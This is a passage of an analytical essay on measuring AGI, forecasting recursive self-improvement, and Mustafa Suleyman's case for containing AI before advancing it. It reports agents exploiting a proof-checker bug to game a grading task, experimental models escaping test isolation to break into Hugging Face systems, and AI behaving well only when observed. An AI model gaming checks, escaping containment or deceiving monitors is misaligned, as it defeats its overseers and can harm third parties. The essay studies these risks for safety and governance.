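Astra's two scores are both useful, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter better shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI designed for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9% score and declared the benchmark saturated. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from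 the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

Other tests showed less progress. Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models independently, gave Astra the same overall score at launch as the model it replaced. Astra made up fewer facts than its predecessor and was better at long pieces of office work, but worse at banking support and scientific programming. Depending on the test, Astra looked like a major advance or no advance at all.

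Harnesses can also improve after a company has finished training a model. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW reports that it completed all the levels once Nvidia wrote a harness for it. A model could therefore pass a safety test with a basic harness and become much more capable when a customer connects it to better software. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including its tools, but concedes that this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. That concern is fair in psychology, but people trying to prevent harm have to count the tools. They should test with the best harness available and leave some margin for better ones. A fixed harness is still useful for tracking progress over time.

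### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out much of what makes a system dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) rejects "human-level AI" as a definition of AGI because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He instead defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI in his sense matches or exceeds the most capable people on all three, a much stricter standard than matching the median person. He thinks people are so effective because they combine these properties, and that a machine with all three could replace them outright.

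*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, gives examples of systems that have one property without the others. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but has little autonomy or ability, and AlphaGo is superb at one game. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful but riskier. Aguirre would still allow many of them, including general and intelligent "oracles" that only answer questions. He calls systems that stay under human control "Tool AI" and warns that they aren't necessarily safe, comparing them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

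Suppose we scored systems out of ten for generality, intelligence and autonomy. An oracle might get 9, 9 and 1, and an office agent 6, 6 and 7. Both total 19, so a limit on the total would apply equally to both. But the oracle's lowest score is 1 and the agent's is 6, so the agent is closer to the region where all three are high. Aguirre doesn't propose such scores, but his account implies some rule of this kind.

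*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, describes AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, generality, goal complexity, and efficacy (how far the agent can affect its surroundings). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and Waymo's self-driving cars. A Waymo car does only one job, but it works without a driver on public roads, where a mistake can kill someone. ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything, but it only produced text for a person to read. Ranking the two by capability would do little to help decide what precautions each one needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that applying identical standards to such different agents will create needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in the oversight of others.

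Efficacy is a useful addition to Aguirre's three properties. Two assistants could be equally autonomous, general and intelligent, but if only one can make bank payments, that one can do far more harm. Much of containment limits efficacy without reducing ability.

These accounts are useful because they identify a property that developers can turn down, but developers can also turn it back up. An oracle becomes an agent if someone writes a program that keeps asking it what to do next and carries out the answers. Companies have strong reasons to do this. Aguirre notes that they were putting vast resources into autonomy and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". He also expects people to strip the safeguards from any powerful model they are free to modify. Low autonomy therefore protects people only as long as somebody enforces it. A limit on capability is cruder and would block some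 harmless oracles, but it also accounts for what a system could easily become.

### Whether "AGI" is too vague to use

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is bad science. If nobody has specified what would count as AGI, no experiment can count against a claim to have built it, and researchers can easily present an exploratory finding as confirmation of a hypothesis. Another is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They also object to definitions, such as Legg and Hutter's, that look purely technical but contain hidden judgements about what matters. They want the field to replace AGI with several specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which seems at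 least as vague as AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held up only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it couldn't be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact results deserve limited weight. The broader point is more convincing. Because these definitions measure different things, more evidence about AI systems won't necessarily make their results agree.

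The argument over Astra was similar. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, and that no generally accepted test exists.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't be proof, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. This position is reasonable, but it means that a clear definition and a matching test didn't settle whether Astra is AGI.

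The vagueness of "AGI" matters more when money depends on the term. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. They suggest that such a contractual threshold may reward a company for delaying the announcement of AGI or being unclear about what its systems can do. Profit is also an odd measure of intelligence. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* points out that a system's economic value changes with demand even if the system stays the same.

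A rule can name a score on a particular test instead of using the word "AGI". Aguilera Briones accepts that alignment research on how systems behave already proceeds without the label.

Notes from the Circus goes further and argues that nobody has shown that intelligence is a quantity at all. It criticizes comparisons like the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in which GPT-2 was a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-school student, for treating children's development as a single line. This is a good objection to extrapolating from such comparisons, but a weaker objection to limits. To apply a limit, testers only need to find out whether a system can do a particular thing, such as break into a well-defended computer network without help, and they can do that even if intelligence isn't a quantity.

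### Small gains and large consequences

A system may quickly become able to do a particular task even when its underlying ability improves slowly. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a mistake on any step ruins it, and mistakes are independent. If the system gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^50.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
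| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes, but the system still fails the whole task more than nine times in ten. At 99%, it usually succeeds. On a benchmark of single steps, the improvement from 95% to 99% would be a rise of four points near the top of the scale. Testers might well attribute that rise to chance, since OpenAI says, as TNW reports, that most evaluations vary by a few points. They might also conclude from the system's failures at 95% that it was safe, which is one reason to ask whether safety results carry over to stronger systems.

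In practice, a system can often correct a mistake before it does any damage. If the system still makes errors on 10% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten of them, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes the task 61% of the time. Better checking therefore has the same effect as making a tenth as many mistakes. Checking one's own work is part of metacognition, one of the faculties that existing tests cover poorly, so evaluators could easily miss this kind of improvement.

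The jump looks less sudden if we measure how long a task the system can complete half the time, instead of its success rate on a 50-step task. That length is about 7 steps at 90% reliability per step, 14 at 95%, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. METR's time horizon uses the same idea, with hours of human work in place of steps. Anyone who tracked this number could anticipate when the system would be able to complete the 50-step task. But they would have to know roughly how long the dangerous task is and which skill to measure, and for a new kind of cyberattack they might know neither.

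ARC Prize saw something similar in its games. It found a "binary-like pattern", in which a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how the game works. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. This evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, and Astra's overall score on the Artificial Analysis index didn't change. That contrast is a little worrying, because an average can stay flat while one ability rises sharply, and that ability might be dangerous.

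### Choosing where to draw a line

The continuum holds in a weaker form. Newer systems are generally more capable than older ones, but AGI has no single arrival date. A system can meet one definition years before another, and may meet some only with the right harness. No experiment will determine the correct place for a limit, so people have to choose one.

The law often sets fixed limits on things that change gradually. Countries set a minimum driving age, even though driving ability develops gradually, because age is easy to check and roughly related to ability. The capability of an AI system is much harder to check. A workable limit would have to specify the tests, the harness, and how much autonomy and access the system may have. It should also be well below the level that people are worried about, since one new model may be enough to turn near-certain failure into likely success.

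It also matters who chooses the definition. Aguilera Briones would ask who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system has met it and who can change it. A definition whose author profits from it may still be right, but it is less suitable as a public standard. The same caution applies to Huang, who sells the chips that AI companies buy, and to Brockman, who helps run the company that built Astra.

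## How fast systems could move from human level to superintelligence

The faster systems improve, the less time people have to build and test safeguards before the next level of capability arrives. If the move from AGI to superintelligence takes twenty years, regulators can study each generation of systems before facing a much stronger one. If it takes two years, most of the safeguards need to be ready at the start. No system has made this move, so forecasters estimate how long it will take from how fast the inputs to AI are growing and whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

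### Effective compute

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, and investment in AI hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware.

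1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Effective compute grows by an estimated 10 times a year, rounded down. At that rate, it grows 1,000 times in three years and 10 billion times in ten.

The algorithmic part is especially uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. They differ partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover the whole process of building a model. With a factor of 10 instead of 3, effective compute would grow 37.5-fold a year, or about 53,000-fold in three years.

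Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that better algorithms help as much with few chips as with many. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some algorithms may therefore help only when a developer has a great many chips. In the extreme case, progress would stop soon after developers stopped adding chips, even if they kept working on algorithms. But researchers may have looked mainly for algorithms that suit large models because they knew more chips were coming. If so, they might find other kinds once chips ran short.

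AI costs would keep falling even if investment stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone cut the cost of a fixed AI workload to a quarter or less each year. If the cost fell fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford an ability that only one company could afford a decade earlier.

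### From compute to capability

Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in compute could produce linear progress in capability, exponential progress, or anything in between. If compute grows tenfold a year and each equal step in capability needs ten times as much compute as the last, capability rises by one step a year, which is linear. If capability instead rises in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold a year, which is exponential.

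Epoch's index follows the linear pattern. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 15 points for every tenfold increase. If algorithmic gains count the same as extra chips, tenfold annual growth in effective compute should add about 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months after GPT-5, scored 17 points higher, which is close to that rate.

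Over the same period, METR's time horizon grew exponentially. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the scale, and neither result measures how quickly the dangers grow.

Diminishing returns are common in AI because computing power is often a poor substitute for a good method. A chess program that tried to examine every possible line of play would run out of computing power long before it played well. Strong engines search too, but they use learned judgement to ignore most lines. Similarly, today's models do better with more time to reason, but according to Genewein and colleagues the benefit levels off fairly soon.

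### Four routes beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The routes could all operate at once, and progress on one could help the others.

The first route is to continue scaling, with larger models, more data and more chips. It is the easiest to forecast because researchers have a decade of trends to extend. A few more tenfold increases in effective compute seem possible in principle, but developers may run out of high-quality human text later this decade.

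A new paradigm could also replace or extend today's approach. Current models mostly stop learning when training ends, and they struggle to make reliable decisions over long periods. Researchers are working on both problems and may solve them by adding parts to the present design. Something entirely different, such as new hardware modelled on the brain, is almost impossible to predict.

A group of AGI systems could reach superintelligence together without any single system getting smarter. A developer with one AGI could run millions of copies and organise them like a company or a research field. Copies can share what they learn much faster than people can, and the developer can start more of them within hours. But human organisations also gain from combining different kinds of specialist, and it's unclear how much a group of nearly identical models gains beyond doing many things at once.

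In recursive improvement, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. They might write better code or design better chips. They can also generate training data for their successors, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself. Groups of agents might also improve if specialising freed resources they could use to expand. Developers already use AI to write research code and help design hardware, which is a weak form of recursive improvement.

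Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow progress. Their discussion suggests that these would affect the four routes very unevenly.

| Friction | What it would slow most | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good training data | scaling | simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Money, chips or energy can't grow fast enough | scaling, including very large collectives | income from AI and more efficient systems |
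| Large neural networks reach their limits | scaling | a new paradigm |
| Research gets harder | new paradigms and recursive improvement | large numbers of AI researchers |
| AI can't form new concepts of its own | scaling a single model, and recursive improvement | collectives, and learning from physical experiments |
| Nobody can reliably grade superhuman work | recursive improvement and collectives | AI help with writing tests and checking answers |
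| Governments or companies slow AI down deliberately | any route, depending on the rules | commercial and military competition |

In many fields, progress has become harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. But if AI could do the research and effective compute grew tenfold each year, then after about 15 months a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money. Genewein and colleagues therefore suspect that the growing difficulty of research will slow progress only a little. That seems optimistic for research that depends on experiments, because 18 times as many researchers don't get results sooner if they are all waiting for the same chips or laboratory.

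The point about new concepts comes from a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, that current models recombine ideas people have already put into words. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on just as much text, but containing only the science known before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If AI must get new concepts from the physical world, it can't improve much faster than people can run experiments, which would rule out the fastest versions of recursive improvement. Still, most human physicists wouldn't have reached relativity from that starting point either, so the example may reflect how much work the discovery took more than a limit specific to machines.

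Grading is a more immediate problem. In a case study the report cites, a group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and many others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no way to stop the others. A successor model trained on those proofs would probably have learned to exploit the checker, and its scores would have gone up anyway.

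### A model of feedback

Recursive improvement could be explosive or could fade away, depending on how strongly each improvement helps produce the next. A simple model makes the difference clear. Let C be capability and E the total research effort so far, with

C = E^r

The exponent r is the return to research. If AI does all the research, a system twice as capable supplies research effort twice as fast.

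Doubling C takes 2^(1/r) times as much total effort, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. Because the effort now arrives twice as fast, the time changes by this factor:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| Return to research, r | First three doublings | Total time for ten doublings |
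|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2 and 3.0 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12 and 24 months | about 510 years |

A safety team that needs six months to prepare for each doubling can keep up if r is 1 and has time to spare if r is 0.5. If r is 2, it falls behind during the second doubling and has only about a month for the sixth.

With r at 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 20.5 months, which is what "singularity" means mathematically. Real systems can't become infinitely capable, and Genewein and colleagues note that growth of this kind in nature normally hits limits and flattens into an S-shape. The model doesn't predict where that would happen, so growth could flatten before AI was much better than people, or long afterwards.

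The result depends heavily on the assumption that r stays constant. Some improvements have a low limit. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. As developers use up such improvements, r could fall below 1, and a period of acceleration would end.

The assumption that research effort doubles when capability does matters just as much. Research also needs chips for experiments and, for now, people. Suppose r is 2 but doubling capability raises research effort by only 32%, because the other inputs haven't grown. Each doubling then takes about 7% longer than the last, so progress gradually slows instead of exploding. In this model, even full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good predicted.

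Doubling capability is also hard to define, because the units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a doubling of algorithmic efficiency in their version of the model, since it is easier to define as getting the same performance from half the computation.

### How strong the feedback is

Their version multiplies three quantities. The first is the return to research, which plays the same role as r. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. If the product is above 1, AI progress can accelerate without any increase in human researchers or training compute. Below 1, the feedback fades unless those inputs keep growing.

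They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They take the third quantity, 6.5 index points, from Epoch's data. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

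The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all, and one well-known study from that year found that it slowed them down. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that even this is very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating on its own.

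The conclusion is plausible but sensitive to the numbers used. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and nothing else changes, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the fourfold gain would be enough. But METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

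An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation also leaves out a slower feedback, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. This could make up for some weakness in the research feedback.

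Anthropic has begun to publish more direct evidence. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

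Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic estimated the shares from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

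Who does the work has changed very quickly, but that doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% took no time and the rest continued at its old pace, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, if people have to spend a lot of time checking its output. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

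Other measures have similar problems. Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code isn't necessarily more progress. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI considered the work worth the compute, but it doesn't show what the work produced.

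Tests of research ability are more informative, and their results are mixed. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models reproduced about 20% of the published results in a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. AI systems also beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Choosing which question to study usually lacks the clear measure of success that reproducing a result or speeding up a program has, and a laboratory that automated everything else would still have to wait for people to choose.

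METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines a risk report from Anthropic, warns that survey answers about how AI affects respondents' work are hard to calibrate. It also criticises Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. That possibility is a good reason not to treat AL5 as the warning sign, because a laboratory where people still made every important decision could move several times faster than it had a year earlier.

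Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In August 2025, experts put the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 at a median of 20%, and skilled forecasters put it at 8%. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2026 that he saw a 60% chance of an AI system being able to build its own successor without help before 2029. These forecasts are compatible, because a system might be able to build its successor but do so no faster than people would have. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. A plan that relies on noticing the acceleration and then responding is therefore risky.

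### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that AI is a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues write that if this is right, AGI's effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt without great disruption.

The wider economy still looks much more like this than like an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Physical and political obstacles are also growing. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress depends on ever more chips,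 such opposition slows AI's development as well as its use.

But slow adoption doesn't show that AI is improving slowly. A developer can use a new model for its own research long before other companies reorganise their work around it. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration in the near term is more likely in narrow capabilities. It would probably be concentrated in software, mathematics and other work where a computer can check the answer, while messier fields changed slowly.

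That kind of acceleration could stop well short of superintelligence, which requires superhuman ability in virtually every field. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right about the economy for years. But a program can also check whether an attempt to break into a computer system succeeded, so hacking could be among the abilities that improve fastest. A developer might need much stronger safeguards for a new model while most businesses have barely noticed a change.

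## The argument for containment first, and what delay costs

Mustafa Suleyman, now chief executive of Microsoft AI, argues that developers who can't predict when AI progress will speed up should put limits in place before they need them. But waiting until those limits work would delay the benefits of advanced AI for everyone. Whether containment should come first therefore depends partly on his argument and partly on how much people would lose by waiting.

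### Suleyman's argument

Suleyman made his case in an essay in November 2025 and a post on X on 7 January 2026. Taken together, they amount to this argument:

1. A superintelligence could keep improving itself, so people would have to contain and align it for as long as it ran.
2. Nobody can yet guarantee that they could do either.
3. Alignment without enforceable limits depends on the system's cooperation.
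4. Enforceable limits should therefore come first.

Suleyman writes in his essay that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee safety. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* reports his view that alignment without enforceable limits is little more than "asking nicely".

Containment could come before alignment or before capability. In the post, Suleyman puts it before alignment because he thinks the industry is trying to steer systems it can't yet control. Elsewhere he puts it before capability. The essay puts avoiding harm ahead of accelerating progress, and in a BBC interview covered in Shehadi's *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI*, he said any future development must be provably containable. A company could put containment before alignment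 just by moving some of its safety budget, and still train larger models, but putting containment before capability might require it to stop training them.

That stronger version also requires the premise that a failure would be bad enough to justify what would be lost by waiting. Doctors prescribe drugs without a guarantee of safety because leaving an illness untreated is also dangerous, and delaying AI could be dangerous too.

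### How well the premises hold up

Small yearly risks add up when containment has to continue indefinitely. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would be about 5%. Suleyman adds that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to stay alert. If 20 developers each ran a superintelligence with that same yearly risk, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would be 63%. Some failures would do little harm, but a safety standard that seems high for one company can be much too low for a whole industry.

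But the need for endless containment comes mostly from self-improvement, which a developer could choose to leave out. In the BBC interview, Suleyman said a system looks uncontrollable to him if it improves itself, sets its own goals and acts with complete autonomy all at once. If a developer fixes a model's weights and tests each new version before using it, people at least know which system they are trying to contain. "Containment first" would still mean repeating the tests for every version, since evidence about a weaker model may not apply to a stronger one.

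Suleyman is right that nobody can guarantee superintelligence will be safe, but almost nothing has such a guarantee. Civil aviation, his favourite example of containment, has none, though engineers know from millions of flights that its accident rate is very low. Superintelligence has no such record, and people might not survive the accidents that would produce one. Suleyman's argument only needs the claim that nobody can show the risk to be low, which is easier to defend than a demand for proof of safety.

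A recent incident supports that claim. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’* reports that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got around the restrictions meant to isolate them and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suleyman called the attack "a warning shot" in a Reuters interview carried in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. If OpenAI couldn't contain these models in a test, nobody should assume it could contain a superintelligence.

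Alignment researchers try to change what a system is disposed to do. A system with the right goals would need no guard, but it is hard to know whether the researchers have succeeded, because a system that behaves well only under observation can get the same test results as one that always behaves well. Limits on what a system can do are therefore valuable in case alignment has failed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has failed badly enough to cause a disaster, and limits would stop 80% of those disasters. The risk falls to 2%. If a much more capable system could get around nearly all the limits, the risk would stay close to 10%. The argument for limits therefore depends on how well they work, as well as on doubts about alignment.

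### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman wants to keep building advanced AI, but in a form he calls "humanist superintelligence". He describes it as AI that works on particular problems within limits, tends to be specific to one domain, and has real restrictions on its autonomy. There might be one system for medicine and another for clean energy, instead of a single system that surpasses people at everything. He hopes this would bring almost all the benefits of AI with less severe containment and alignment problems.

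His main example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for medical diagnosis. He writes that it solved 85% of the case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors "max out at about 20%" and order many more expensive tests. These figures come from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 of the journal's cases into an interactive exercise. The diagnostician starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions and orders tests, each with an estimated price, then commits to a diagnosis.

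The comparison group was 21 American and British generalist doctors, who worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. In ordinary practice, a family doctor with a baffling patient would look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The 20% was also an average, so some doctors scored higher. Fairer conditions would probably narrow the gap, though we can't tell from the study by how much.

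The claim about expensive tests holds only for the version of MAI-DxO that reached about 80% accuracy, which cost around $2,400 per case, compared with almost $3,000 for the doctors. The version that reached 85% cost about $7,200. The cases were also unusually hard, and none of the patients was healthy, so the study doesn't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

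Even a perfect result wouldn't show that narrow systems are enough. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that coordinates a language model by having it play a panel of doctors with different jobs. It performed best with OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model. o3 scored nearly 79% without the orchestrator, so most of the diagnostic ability came from the general model. A hospital could tightly restrict the medical product while the underlying model remained available for other uses.

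Suleyman's other examples aren't all narrow either. He wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps with learning, work and everyday tasks. Such a companion would need broad knowledge and access to much of its user's life, so containing it would depend mostly on the restrictions on its autonomy.

Narrow systems may also lose to general ones. If a general model can do a narrow model's job after a little extra training, few companies will pay to build a narrow one from scratch. Suleyman concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, which he calls a collective action problem. One reply is that buyers don't always want the most general product. A hospital might prefer a slightly weaker system that it can test thoroughly. This is plausible for hospitals and banks but less so for AI laboratories, which would gain a great deal from a general, autonomous researcher.

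### When containment depends on alignment

Another objection is that containing a far more capable system may itself require alignment. People couldn't check everything the system did, so they would probably use other AI systems to monitor it and would need some reason to trust them. The monitors might have to be nearly as capable as the system itself, in which case developers would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could rely on containment.

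Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models has this difficulty. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes the draft, which Microsoft opened for six weeks of public consultation in September. Under the draft, models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must not set goals independently, extend their own access or hide their actions from auditors. The code ranks above the policies of the business using the model, which rank above the user's instructions. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail any task it can't complete without breaking the code.

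Microsoft hasn't trained any current model on the code, but plans to use a revised version in developing its models from 2027. Training a model to follow rules is a form of alignment, even if the rules are about accepting control, so by Suleyman's own standard, much of the code amounts to asking nicely.

Microsoft can enforce parts of the code from outside the model. The code requires models to use only the access that a task needs, and a company can withhold a password even if the model doesn't comply. Shutdown is harder to enforce, because switching off a computer won't help if the system has already copied itself elsewhere or hidden what it was doing. Help Net Security also lists monitoring, guardrails and safety evaluations, so the code doesn't rely on training alone. How well these measures would protect against a very capable system is a technical question.

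Suleyman could reply that containment doesn't have to work forever to be worth doing first. While systems are weak enough for ordinary security and human review to contain them, researchers have a chance to find alignment failures before they become disastrous. Limiting what a system can become is a stronger safeguard, because no one has to outwit a system that hasn't been built. His argument is therefore most convincing as a reason to limit capability until there is evidence of safety, and much less convincing as a reason to build a superintelligence and then try to contain it.

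### Microsoft's own interests

In 2026, Suleyman extended the argument to how developers shape a model's character. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports his warning that Anthropic's training methods could make AI impossible to control. He told the BBC that companies building systems with their own objectives, money and assets were "seeding a new silicon species". *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him as saying that the species would compete with people for resources no matter how much it loved them.

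This is a stronger claim than the one in the January post, where the worry was that alignment might fail. It means that even a system that cares about people could harm them, much as two friendly companies can compete for the same customers. But Suleyman also says that AI systems have no innate preferences or underlying motivations. The danger he describes would therefore have to come from goals and property that people gave these systems, and people could decide not to give them either.

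In a later essay, Suleyman wrote that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop AI development until developers could design the consciousness out. Business Today's *Stop AI development if…* reports that he has seen no evidence of it. Consciousness is a separate problem from control, though, because a system with no experiences could still pursue a goal dangerously well, and a conscious one could be harmless.

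He makes a similar promise about control in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), where he says that Microsoft won't continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us". Nobody could hold him to either promise without a test, but there is no agreed test for consciousness, and "potential" could cover almost any advanced agent or none.

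Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the argument. Its agreement with OpenAI prevented it from pursuing AGI independently until October 2025. NDTV Profit puts its stake in OpenAI at about 27%. The web page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also advertises the company's reasoning, coding, image and voice models. A company that entered the competition late would benefit if its rivals slowed down, or if customers came to value control more than ability.

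None of this makes his premises false, and the argument applies to Microsoft as much as to anyone. According to TechRadar, the company has indicated that it would give up some capability to keep its models under human control. That promise is easy to keep until it means losing an important product or customer. In *Microsoft AI chief*, an interview with Herrera (2026), Suleyman called on laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties, but declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. He also listed unsettled questions about placing independent evaluators inside companies, including who would be neutral and what the evaluators would do.

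### When a delay is worth it

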